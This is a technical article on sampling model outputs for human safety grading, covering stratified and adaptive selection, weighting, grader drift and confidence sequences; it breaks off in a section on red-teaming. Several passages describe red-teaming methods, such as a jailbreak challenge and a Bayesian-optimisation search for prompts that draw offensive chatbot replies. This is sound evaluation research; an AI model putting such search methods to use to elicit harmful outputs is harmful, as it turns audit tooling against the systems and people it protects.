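# Selecting model outputs for human safety grading when graders' standards change

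## Safety grading, selective sampling and changing standards

In safety grading, people called graders read an artificial intelligence model's outputs and judge whether an output is safe, how harmful it is, or which of two outputs is worse. The model is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and each reply is an output. Graders normally follow a rubric, which is a set of written instructions about what counts as unsafe.

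Safety audits use grades either to estimate how often a model fails or to compare models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a comparison in which psychiatrists and psychologists read more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and judged whether each was desirable. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from its predecessor, GPT-4o, depending on the category.

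In red-teaming, graders judge the outputs of deliberate attempts to make a model fail. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace the practice from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, through cybersecurity to AI. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled to attack three systems in a pilot run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in autumn 2024. Participants tried to draw harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and plot spoilers from a television guide. Other people, whom NIST calls assessors, annotated the results.

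NIST (2025) counts both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations. Across the whole pilot, which also included scripted tests and ordinary use, four annotators made 964 risk judgements. They judged that the system had violated its rules in 185 cases and had not in 445, and they could not tell in 111. They gave no verdict in the other 223 because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question.

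### Why people grade a sample, and how to draw it

Large safety evaluations can produce more outputs than people can read. In a month-long challenge in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025), the company that hosted it. A grader who spent one minute on each attempt would need 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers therefore let automated systems judge first, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute ruled on appeals that needed a detailed review.

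An automatic judge is a model that can score every output cheaply, but its verdicts differ from people's by amounts that are hard to predict. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), automatic and human labels agreed on 80% of 200 responses, and the judge missed about a quarter of the failures that the human grader found. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports 93% agreement on 100 responses drawn evenly from 10,500. Agreement was only 60% on 25 further responses that the judge had labelled with high confidence, either as safe or as a failure to understand the prompt. So auditors still have people grade some outputs, usually a small share. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators graded 185 of 6,830 responses to harmful requests.

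Suppose an auditor has 10,000 stored outputs and a budget of 400 grades. An automatic judge labels 8,000 of the outputs clear and 2,000 borderline. A grader's standard is the rule the grader applies in practice, which may differ from the written rubric. If 1% of the clear outputs and 30% of the borderline outputs are unsafe under the standard graders hold on the first day, there are 680 unsafe outputs (80 clear and 600 borderline), and the true failure rate is 6.8%. The auditor knows the sizes of the two groups but has to estimate the failure rates.

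The simplest plan is a simple random sample, in which every possible set of 400 outputs is equally likely to be chosen. Each output has a 4% chance of being graded. Averaged over all possible samples, the share of unsafe grades equals the true rate, however much the outputs vary and however bad the automatic judge is. The auditor can also calculate how far a single sample's result is likely to be from the true rate. Here, about 95 samples in 100 would give a figure between roughly 4.4% and 9.2%.

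Much of the grading effort would be wasted. About 320 of the 400 grades would go to clear outputs, and graders would find only about three unsafe ones among them. The problem is much worse for rarer harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Four hundred messages drawn at random would most likely contain none, let alone a bad reply to one.

Auditors therefore give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others. *Metric Match* (2026) describes two approaches, labelling a random subset or favouring the items that contribute most to the uncertainty of the estimate, which gives a more accurate result for the same budget. In the example, the auditor might treat the clear and borderline outputs as separate strata (groups with similar automatic scores) and draw 200 from each. Graders would then expect to find 62 unsafe outputs, compared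 with about 27 in a simple random sample.

The unweighted unsafe rate in the sample is 62 out of 400, or 15.5%, more than twice the true rate. The auditor can correct this because she knows each output's selection probability, the chance that it goes to a grader, which is 2.5% for a clear output and 10% for a borderline one. Each clear output in the sample therefore represents 40 clear outputs, including itself, and each borderline one represents 10. The 2 unsafe clear outputs represent 80 and the 60 unsafe borderline ones represent 600, which gives the correct total of 680. This method is called inverse-probability weighting.

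Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same logic at Pinterest, where violating posts are too rare for plain random sampling to find enough of them each day. A risk score raises the chance that a post enters the sample, but the score never becomes the label. A score that deteriorates therefore tends to widen the margin of error and leaves the estimate centred on the right value. (Pinterest uses a language model for most of the labelling and people to check it.)

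Weighting fails when the selection probabilities are unknown. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) includes a human audit of 240 responses that deliberately over-represents cases where automatic judges disagreed, and it warns that the proportions in the audit are not estimates of how often attacks succeed. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its mental health tests, which use conversations chosen for their difficulty. Weighting also fails when a probability is zero. If the auditor never sends clear outputs to a grader, no weighting can recover the 80 unsafe ones among them. The same limit applies to comparisons between models. A theorem in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, when the chance of asking people about a pair of models shrinks towards zero, their noisy preferences no longer allow an estimate of the usual precision, even with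 help from a fixed automatic judge.

All of this assumes that a response would get the same human grade whenever it was read. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), for instance, uses a weak automatic judge to direct human review, and aims to ensure that only a small, chosen fraction of the responses "a human would deem unsafe" escape that review. Sampling theory usually makes the same assumption, treating the choice of outputs as random and each output's grade as fixed. If graders change their rule partway through, an output's grade also depends on when it is graded.

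### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change in graders' standards during one audit. It takes three forms, which call for different remedies.

In a severity shift, the level of harm needed for an "unsafe" grade rises or falls. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car. On Monday a grader fails only replies that give usable steps. By Friday she also fails replies that describe the method only vaguely. She is still judging the amount of practical help, but her threshold has dropped. Such a shift may not affect every kind of harm equally. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that reviewers differed in strictness on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on questions of fact, such as whether a video froze. A grader's own strictness probably changes over time in the same uneven way, more on "is this too detailed?" than on "does this name a dose?"

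In a criteria change, graders change how much weight they give to features of an output, or add or drop a criterion. A grader reviewing conversations about suicide may at first check only whether the reply describes a method. After reading several replies that describe no method but ignore the user's distress, he starts to fail any reply that does not point to a crisis line. This changes the grades of a different set of replies than a lower threshold would. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the related term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine practitioners revise their criteria as they graded outputs.

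In a reliability change, grades become more or less noisy while the grading rule stays the same. For example, a grader tired after three hours of abusive transcripts might skim a long reply, miss the dangerous dose in its last paragraph, and then fail a harmless news summary. Practice, by contrast, can make grades steadier. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that some people who labelled images became less accurate within a single session. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found longer runs of the same label in later batches, a common sign of fatigue. In safety work, the material may add to the strain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the documented psychological toll of content moderation makes shifts in graders' state plausible, but notes that direct evidence from people who rank model outputs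 is limited.

The kinds of drift are hard to tell apart in practice. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study first failed any output in which one extracted name was not a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the names were. This change could be described as a reinterpreted criterion or as a looser threshold on an old one. An auditor also cannot identify the kind of drift from a rising share of unsafe grades, because a lower threshold and an added criterion both raise it. Noise alone can raise it too when most outputs are safe, because graders then have far more chances to mark a safe output unsafe than to miss an unsafe one.

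Disagreement between graders is different from drift in their standards. The clinicians in OpenAI's audit reached the same conclusion about a response only 71% to 77% of the time. That measures differences of opinion at one moment, which can stay constant for months. If one grader always fails 5% of a given set of outputs and another always fails 9%, neither has drifted, but the average failure rate will still rise if the stricter grader takes on more of the work. Close agreement is more misleading, because two graders who become stricter together will go on agreeing. In the *Component Translation* audit, two annotators agreed on 182 of 183 clear-cut unsafe-or-not labels, which suggests they read the rubric the same way at the time but doesn't rule out a shared change in standards.

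If an audit grades fresh outputs each week and the share graded unsafe rises, the rise alone doesn't show whether the model has become less safe or the graders have become stricter. *Reliability of AI Agents* acknowledges that it could not distinguish drift shared by both of its reviewers from change in the system under review, and assumes that no shared drift occurred. *Who Drifted* (2026) demonstrates the same problem using automatic judges. Instructing a judge to choose the lower score when undecided lowered its scores on nearly every criterion.

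Holding the model fixed helps show whether grading standards or outputs have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models' answers. It includes only models whose versions never changed, and still finds that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. These votes concern the general quality of answers, so they suggest what could happen in safety grading but don't measure it directly. An audit of stored outputs can hold the text itself fixed, so if the same output gets a different grade in week three, the change comes from the grading. If the outputs differ from week to week, grades could also change because the later batch contains worse material.

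### Choosing a target standard

When the grading standard changes during an audit, the true failure rate depends on which standard is applied. In the running example, 680 of the 10,000 outputs are unsafe under the first day's standard, but the count may well differ under the last day's standard, even though the outputs are the same. The auditor therefore has to choose a target standard, which is the standard the reported result should reflect. It can be the first day's standard, the last day's, the average over the audit, or a fixed reference such as the rulings of a senior panel.

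Which standard to use depends on what the result is for. If a company set its pass mark before grading began, the first standard matches that mark. If graders learned something from the outputs, there is a case for using the last one. Several of Shankar and colleagues' participants went back to correct earlier grades, which suggests that they thought their later view was better. But their criteria also adapted to the outputs they happened to see, which casts doubt on the idea that graders converge on a settled truth. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues go further and describe harmfulness as something that people construct through their choices of prompts, categories and measures. On either view, the latest standard is not necessarily the correct one.

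A fixed reference suits comparisons across time, because otherwise changes in the rules can be mistaken for changes in the models. OpenAI cautions that its guides to good and bad behaviour will keep evolving, so later figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues explicitly define a violation by the policy in effect that day rather than a fixed one, so their daily series can shift when the policy changes. *FlexGuard* (2026) includes a strictness setting in its notation for every safety label. The setting can differ between deployments and over time, and the same output can be safe under one setting and unsafe under another. An auditor who takes this approach must report the setting along with the rate.

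A change in a grader's reliability alone does not raise the problem. A tired grader still has the same rule in mind, and the auditor wants the grade that the grader would have given by applying that rule carefully.

Auditors who don't choose which standard to measure against usually end up with an average of the standards used during the audit. If the outputs arrive in random order and the auditor pools all the grades, each day's standard counts in proportion to the number of grades made that day. If graders work through the clear outputs first and the borderline ones last, the result combines an early standard for the clear outputs with a late standard for the borderline ones, and may not equal the failure rate under any standard a grader held.

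## Choosing single outputs to estimate how often a model fails

Suppose for now that graders keep the same standard throughout. An auditor can then estimate the failure rate more precisely from 400 grades by choosing more carefully which outputs to grade and by using the automatic scores of the 9,600 ungraded outputs.

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically be from the true rate if the auditor repeated the sampling many times. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true rate. Many studies instead report the mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the standard error when the estimate is right on average. This MSE is inversely proportional to the number of grades, so lowering it by 20% improves precision as much as collecting 25% more grades.

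### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

A simple random sample of 400 from the running example contains 80 borderline outputs on average, but a given sample might contain 65 or 95. Because borderline outputs are far more likely to be unsafe, this variation shifts the estimate. Stratified sampling removes this variation by fixing in advance how many outputs to draw from each stratum. The auditor draws that many at random within each stratum, then weights each stratum's unsafe share by the stratum's size. Here the estimate is 0.8 times the unsafe share among the graded clear outputs plus 0.2 times the unsafe share among the graded borderline ones.

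The precision depends on each stratum's share of the pool (W), its number of grades (n) and the standard deviation of its grades (S). For yes-or-no grades with an unsafe rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)), which comes to 0.099 for the clear outputs and 0.458 for the borderline ones. The squared standard error is the sum, over the strata, of

W² × S² / n

If the auditor splits her grades between the strata in proportion to their size, she grades 320 clear outputs and 80 borderline ones. The variance of her estimate is 0.64 × 0.0099/320 + 0.04 × 0.21/80, or about 0.000125, so the standard error is 1.12 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 outputs has a standard error of √(0.068 × 0.932/400), or 1.26 points.

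Proportional sampling still puts four-fifths of the grades on clear outputs, nearly all of which are safe. An extra grade improves the estimate most where grades are hard to predict. Neyman allocation therefore assigns grades to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its grades. This is 8,000 × 0.0995 = 796 for the clear outputs and 2,000 × 0.458 = 917 for the borderline outputs. Dividing 400 grades in that ratio gives about 186 clear and 214 borderline grades, and the standard error falls to 0.86 points. A simple random sample would need about 860 grades to reach the same standard error.

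| Design | Clear grades | Borderline grades | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 320 | about 80 | 1.26 |
| Proportional strata | 320 | 80 | 1.12 |
| Equal strata | 200 | 200 | 0.86 |
| Neyman allocation | 186 | 214 | 0.86 |
| Neyman formula with an overconfident judge | 32 | 368 | 1.48 |

(These figures leave out a small correction for drawing without replacement from a finite pool. It would lower the first one to 1.23.)

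The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations until people have graded the outputs, so she has to guess them from the judge's scores. Small mistakes hardly matter, since an equal split does almost exactly as well as the optimum, but large ones matter a lot. If the judge's scores implied that only one clear output in 10,000 was unsafe when the true figure was one in 100, the formula would assign only 32 grades to the clear stratum, and the estimate would be less precise than one from a simple random sample.

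### Correcting the judge's predictions with human grades

Inverse-probability weighting counts an output as (R/π)Y, where Y is 1 if a grader would call the output unsafe and 0 if not, π is the probability that the auditor selects it, and R is 1 if she selects it and 0 if she doesn't. Since R equals 1 with probability π, the average of R/π is 1, so the output counts as Y on average.

The selection probabilities can change during the audit. In adaptive selection, the auditor chooses the next output based on the grades she already has. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that weighting is still right on average in this case, as long as each probability depends only on information available before the output's own grade.

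Plain weighting wastes information, because an ungraded output counts as zero even though the judge has scored it. A better estimator starts from the judge's prediction m(X), the predicted chance that an output with features X is unsafe, and adds a weighted correction whenever there is a human grade:

m(X) + (R/π)(Y − m(X))

Because R/π averages 1, the expression averages m(X) + Y − m(X) = Y. Take a borderline output with a prediction of 0.3 and a selection probability of 10%. If nobody grades it, it counts as 0.3. If a grader calls it unsafe, it counts as 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3, and if the grader calls it safe, it counts as 0.3 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.7. Its value therefore averages 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1 if the output is unsafe, and 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.7 = 0 if it is safe. The auditor averages these values over all 10,000 outputs.

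The quality of the judge plays no part in that argument, so a bad judge can't bias the result. It can make the result less precise. If m(X) is the correct average grade for outputs with features X, the variance per output is

Var(m(X)) + E[σ²(X)/π(X)]

where σ²(X) is the variance of human grades among outputs that look the same to the judge. The selection rule affects only the second term, and for a given number of grades that term is smallest when π is proportional to σ. This is Neyman's rule applied to single outputs. When the judge's predictions are imperfect, the best π is proportional to the square root of their expected squared error. Zrnic and Candès built a method on this idea in 2024 and called it active statistical inference.

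In the running example, the correction adds almost nothing to stratification. The judge gives every output in a stratum the same label, so its predictions can't distinguish unsafe borderline outputs from safe ones. If the judge could separate 1,000 borderline outputs with a 50% unsafe rate from 1,000 with a 10% rate, the average variance within the borderline group would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. The auditor could get this reduction either through the correction or by splitting the stratum in two and sampling each half. Doing both would add little, since both use the same information.

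When failures are rare, even a judge that looks accurate may not help the correction. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that when every output has the same selection probability, the judge's predictions are worth using without scaling them down only if their mean squared error is lower than the variance of the human grades, by a margin that depends on the judge's cost. At a failure rate of 6.8%, that variance is 0.063. A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts and agrees with people on 93% of outputs has a mean squared error of 0.07, so using its verdicts unscaled would make the estimate worse than leaving them out. An auditor can avoid this by using predicted probabilities instead of verdicts, or by multiplying the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, but one fitted to the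 same few grades may not.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out how many outputs are worth scoring at all. If the auditor selects outputs for people at a single fixed rate, the best rate is

√( (judge's cost / grader's cost) × MSE / (variance of human grades − MSE) )

Suppose the judge predicts a failure rate of 1% for clear outputs and 30% for borderline ones, and a human grade costs 100 times as much as an automatic score. The mean squared error is then about 0.050, and the best share of scored outputs to send to human graders is 19%. An auditor who can afford 400 human grades would do best to have the judge score about 2,100 outputs from a large stream. Any further money would improve the estimate more if she spent it on human grades.

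### Why every output needs a minimum selection probability

Weighting fails when a selection probability is zero, and when the probability is tiny, the estimate is unbiased but nearly useless. Suppose the auditor gives each of the 8,000 clear outputs a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. She grades about eight of them, and in 92% of audits she selects none of the 80 unsafe ones, so her estimate is around 6.0%. In most of the other audits she selects exactly one, which counts as 1,000 outputs and raises the estimate to around 16%. Almost no single audit gives an estimate near 6.8%, the average over many audits.

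Selection rules therefore keep each output's chance of being graded from falling too low. Gao and colleagues require every probability to exceed a fixed minimum. Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with a uniform one because the judge's estimated error may be close to zero for an output on which it is badly wrong, as Sfyraki and Wang (2026) explain in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*. If the two rules have equal weight and the auditor can grade 4% of the outputs, every output has at least a 2% chance of being selected, so no grade counts for more than 50 outputs in the estimate.

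At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues select posts according to their number of views multiplied by a risk score, and they add a small constant to the score so that the lowest-scoring posts keep a chance of selection. They also monitor how uneven the weights have become using the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the equal split in the running example, with weights of 40 and 10, the effective sample size is 294. That number understates the design's precision, which matches that of about 860 random grades, because it reflects the precision lost to unequal weights but not the precision gained by sampling more where grades vary. Pinterest's dashboards show the effective sample size alongside the share of violations in the sample and the width of the interval.

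### Confidence sequences and early stopping

Grades usually arrive one at a time, and an auditor may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. For example, a company might only need to know whether the failure rate is below 10%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow early stopping, because it contains the true rate in 95% of audits only when the number of grades is fixed in advance. An auditor who checks the interval repeatedly as grades arrive has more chances to be wrong. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses the true rate is about 19%.

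A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each grade, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore stop at any time, and the latest interval will still have at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate. However, it will be wider than an ordinary confidence interval based on the same number of grades.

One way to build a confidence sequence uses betting. For each candidate rate, such as 10%, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against that rate before each new output. If the true rate is 10%, the bets are fair, and the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches $20, the auditor rules out 10%. The interval at any moment contains all the candidate rates that the auditor hasn't ruled out. The gambler bets on the weighted scores described above, which average zero under the correct candidate even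 when earlier grades guide the selection. The probability floor also limits how large a single score can be, and so how much the gambler can lose on it.

Gao and colleagues combine this construction with adaptive selection. Their method selects outputs at random until it has about 30 human labels, then sends outputs to people in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of the human label, which it updates as labels arrive. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the strongest competing method needed about 1,100. An interval that wide may be enough for a win rate near 50% but would be of little use for a failure rate of 6.8%. The guarantee also assumes that human labels come from a distribution that never changes.

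### Recent tests of selective grading

Researchers usually test selection rules on data that is already fully labeled. They hide the labels, reveal only those for the outputs the rule selects, and compare the estimated failure rate with the rate calculated from all the labels.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, did this with language models that classified short texts, such as film reviews and forum posts. Active testing means choosing test items by how useful they are expected to be for the estimate. They used a second model, the surrogate, to predict this. They were more likely to select a text if the surrogate's predictions implied that the model under test would do badly on it, and they then weighted each result to correct for the unequal selection. The estimation error was 32% lower than with random selection (the median across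 datasets, models and numbers of labels). The surrogate could be small, and one with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion.

The method failed on one combination of models and film reviews because many of the labels were wrong. The researchers inspected the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabeled. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. A likely explanation is that the surrogate and the tested model agreed on these texts, so the rule rarely selected them, and when it did, it multiplied a large loss by a large weight. Grading errors can have the same effect in a safety audit. Under Neyman allocation, each grade in the clear stratum stands for 43 outputs, so if a grader mistakenly marks one safe output unsafe, the estimated failure rate rises by 0.43 percentage points, or half a standard error.

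Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted Berrada and colleagues' approach to models that write out their answers, and found that it did no better than random selection. They attribute this to the individual weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model. Their own method has a smaller model answer each question ten times, then groups the questions into strata by how much the answers vary in meaning. It uses the agreement among the ten answers as a guide to the standard deviation in each stratum. Across four sets of exam-style questions, it matched the precision of random selection with 15% to 28% fewer labels (at best, 144 instead of 200).

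In their comparison of allocation rules on one of these sets, proportional strata had 91.4% of the MSE of random sampling, their rule had 83.7%, and true Neyman allocation, which requires knowing all the answers, had 82.8%. Simulation noise makes these differences imprecise. At 100 labels, their rule beat true Neyman allocation by five points, and most of that gap must be noise because true Neyman allocation is the best possible division for those strata. Their rule also limits how unevenly it samples. It adds a constant of 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, so an output in the most favoured stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be selected as one in the least favoured.

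Angelopoulos and colleagues report larger savings. To estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions with a typical error of five points, their method needed about 40% of the budget of the standard approach. But that test used no human raters. The expensive rater was a majority vote of ten judgements from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a smaller Google model trained to predict those judgements. Another of their tests used human labels from AttributedQA, a dataset of answers with cited evidence, in which people had judged whether the evidence supported each answer. Combining cheap and expensive ratings helped there too, but choosing items by the judge's uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random. The uncertainty estimates seem to have been the problem, because a version given the judge's true errors often did much better.

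Sfyraki and Wang raise a similar doubt about active statistical inference. They reran its public code on a post-election survey with different mixtures of the uncertainty-based rule and the uniform rule. The uniform rule alone gave slightly narrower intervals than the original half-and-half mixture. It was also about as good or better on two other real datasets and a synthetic one.

Pinterest's system is closer to a safety audit because it deals with real harms. Over a year of daily runs, Dobi and colleagues compared sampling based on views alone with sampling based on views and risk scores. With the same number of labels, using risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample across several policies. It also gave narrower intervals in a simulation with rare violations. When the team replaces the model that produces the risk scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side.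 The two estimates should agree within their margins of error, and a larger gap would suggest a fault in the weighting.

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how often models refuse prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The same model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth, so storing only one output per prompt can miss a failure. They give each prompt its own refusal rate and update a probability distribution for that rate after each run. If all rates are equally likely at the start, nine refusals in ten runs give an estimate of 10/12, or 83%. They use the remaining uncertainty to help choose which prompt to run next. This saves model runs rather than human grades. The method also assumes that the judge, human or automatic, always gives the same output the same label.

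### When simple strata do as well

Most of these savings are relative to random sampling or to another complex method. An auditor who has automatic scores could instead sort the outputs into strata by score, sample each stratum in proportion to its size, and average the results. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) use this simple design as the benchmark in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, and tested it on three sets of human preferences between answers and on 19 question-answering systems from AttributedQA. In the main tests, a quarter of the items had human labels, and each natural group, such as a type of task, was split into ten strata by score.

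Stratifying by score clearly reduced the MSE. Without score strata, the MSE was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. Correcting the stratified estimate with the judge's predictions helped little. Even the best possible linear correction, which the researchers calculated from the full set of human labels, lowered the MSE by only 1.00% to 5.27%. The same kinds of correction had helped a lot when there was a single stratum per group. As in the divided borderline stratum, stratification and correction used the same information.

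Unequal allocation had larger effects in both directions. The researchers estimated each stratum's standard deviation from the judge's scores and divided the labels accordingly. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and raised it for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The system with the largest reduction had five low-scoring strata in which human labels didn't vary at all, so moving labels from those strata to others could only help. For the system with the largest increase, the judge gave every answer in the top stratum a probability near 1 of being supported by the evidence, but people agreed in only 77% of cases. Unequal allocation cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme raised the MSE in 26 of 27 tests, and making them less extreme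 lowered it in 20.

An auditor could try to avoid this mistake by using some of her grades for a pilot that shows where human grades vary. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this with about a fifth of their grades. If the pilot finds no unsafe outputs in a stratum by chance, the stratum looks uniform and gets few further grades, so its estimated failure rate stays too low. If the pilot finds unusually many by chance, the stratum gets many more grades, which bring the estimate closer to the true rate. Pooling all the grades can therefore bias the overall estimate, by up to 1.83 percentage points in these tests. Unbiased ways of combining the grades exist, but with them the pilot-based design beat proportional strata for at most one of the 19 systems.

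Methods that select individual items did little better. A recent robust version of active statistical inference beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat proportional strata for only four. It also controls the number of labels only on average, and went over budget in about 48% of runs.

The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. When the researchers used pilot results to set the allocation and then pooled the labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of runs, depending on the system. Averaging the pilot-based allocation with the score-based one gave lower MSE than the score-based allocation alone for 17 of 19 systems, but its intervals still contained the true value in only 88% to 94% of runs. Coverage was low partly because of bias and partly because the estimated standard errors were usually too small,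 with very large ones in a few samples bringing up the average.

This second problem is easy to see when failures are rare. In the running example, an auditor who grades only 32 clear outputs finds no unsafe ones in about 72% of audits. The usual formula then treats the clear stratum as having no uncertainty, which makes the interval too narrow. The chance of finding no unsafe clear outputs falls to about 15% with 186 clear grades and 4% with 320. Proportional sampling is less precise on average in this example, but it is less likely to understate the uncertainty.

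Estimating most models' failure rates more precisely doesn't guarantee a better choice between them. With 250 labels for each of the 19 models, score-based allocation picked the best model in 97.2% of runs, and proportional strata did so in 99.1%. With 100 labels each, those rates fell to 85.8% and 89.9%. A comparison depends on the error in the difference between two estimates. When two models are tested on the same questions, their errors tend to move together and partly cancel, but giving each model its own allocation can weaken that effect.

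Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore recommend proportional sampling within about five to ten score strata as a starting point, with fewer strata when labels are scarce. More elaborate methods should be used only after they have worked well on similar data that people have already labelled. However, none of their datasets concerns safety, and neither does most of the other evidence.

| Study | Material | What the labels record | Bearing on safety |
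|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | Reviews, news, forum posts, exam questions | Correct category or answer | One dataset, on recognising hate speech |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Exam-style questions | Correct answer | None |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, AttributedQA | Preference (from an AI model), factual support | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, political articles, news | Preference, political leaning, misinformation | Misinformation in news, not in model outputs |
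| Dobi and colleagues | Pinterest posts | Policy violation (mostly from an AI model) | Direct, but for users' posts |
| Longjohn and colleagues | Adversarial prompts, dialogues | Refusal, preference | Direct, but selects prompts to run |
| Liu, Zou and colleagues | Three preference datasets, AttributedQA | Preference, factual support | None |

Safety audits of rare failures may gain more from unequal allocation than preference tests do. If people prefer a model's answer 30% of the time in one stratum and 50% in another, the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.50, so Neyman allocation is almost the same as proportional allocation. In the running example, the borderline stratum's standard deviation is 4.6 times that of the clear stratum, and Neyman allocation lowers the MSE by 41% compared with proportional allocation. But safety audits can also lose more accuracy if the judge is overconfident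 about the outputs it calls clear.

The auditor can limit that loss by averaging the overconfident judge's allocation (32 clear and 368 borderline outputs) with the proportional one (320 and 80). She then grades 176 clear and 224 borderline outputs, and the standard error is 0.86 points instead of 1.48. This is so close to the optimum only by luck. If the judge had been right, averaging the true Neyman allocation with the proportional one would have given a standard error of 0.91 points, still well below the 1.12 from proportional allocation alone.

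## Choosing outputs in red-teaming, where the aim is to find failures

A red team usually wants to find many different failures so that developers can fix them, which calls for a different choice of outputs than estimating a failure rate does. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) treats the two goals as separate mathematical problems. It defines active search as uncovering as many members of a class as possible, and active surveying as predicting what proportion of the whole belongs to that class. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners and found that their disciplinary backgrounds shaped whether they treated red-teaming as exploration or as classification.

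In the running example, Neyman allocation spreads the 400 grades over both strata and should turn up about 66 unsafe outputs. An auditor who only wants to find failures would spend all 400 grades on borderline outputs and expect 120 unsafe ones, but she wouldn't learn the overall failure rate.

If a reliable judge gives an output a 95% chance of being unsafe, that output is one of the best candidates in a search for failures, but grading it adds little to an estimate because the answer is nearly certain.

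### How an adaptive search works

In an adaptive search, a program scores the ungraded candidates and sends the most promising ones to graders. It then uses their grades to update the scores and chooses again. The candidates can be stored outputs or prompts that the model hasn't answered yet. With prompts, the search saves model runs as well as grading.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, built such a loop for prompts. In one test, they could send 20,000 prompts from a pool of a million machine-written ones to BlenderBot-3B, a small chatbot. A classifier scored each reply from −1 to 1, and replies scoring above 0 counted as offensive. Lee and colleagues suggest that human graders could replace the classifier, but they didn't test this.

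The method starts with randomly chosen prompts. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an untried prompt's score from the scores of similar prompts and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The method uses the predicted score and the standard deviation to choose the next batch of prompts, and refits the model when the new scores arrive.

### Selection by predicted harm

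The simplest rule is to select the candidates that look most harmful. Lee and colleagues tested it by sending the chatbot the prompts that a classifier had rated most offensive. They compared this with random selection and with two versions of their adaptive method, one of which also used these ratings. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew an offensive reply. The last row is for GPT-3 instead of BlenderBot-3B, with 10,000 prompts and toxicity as the measure.

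| Pool of prompts | Random | Highest-rated prompts | Adaptive | Adaptive with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 |
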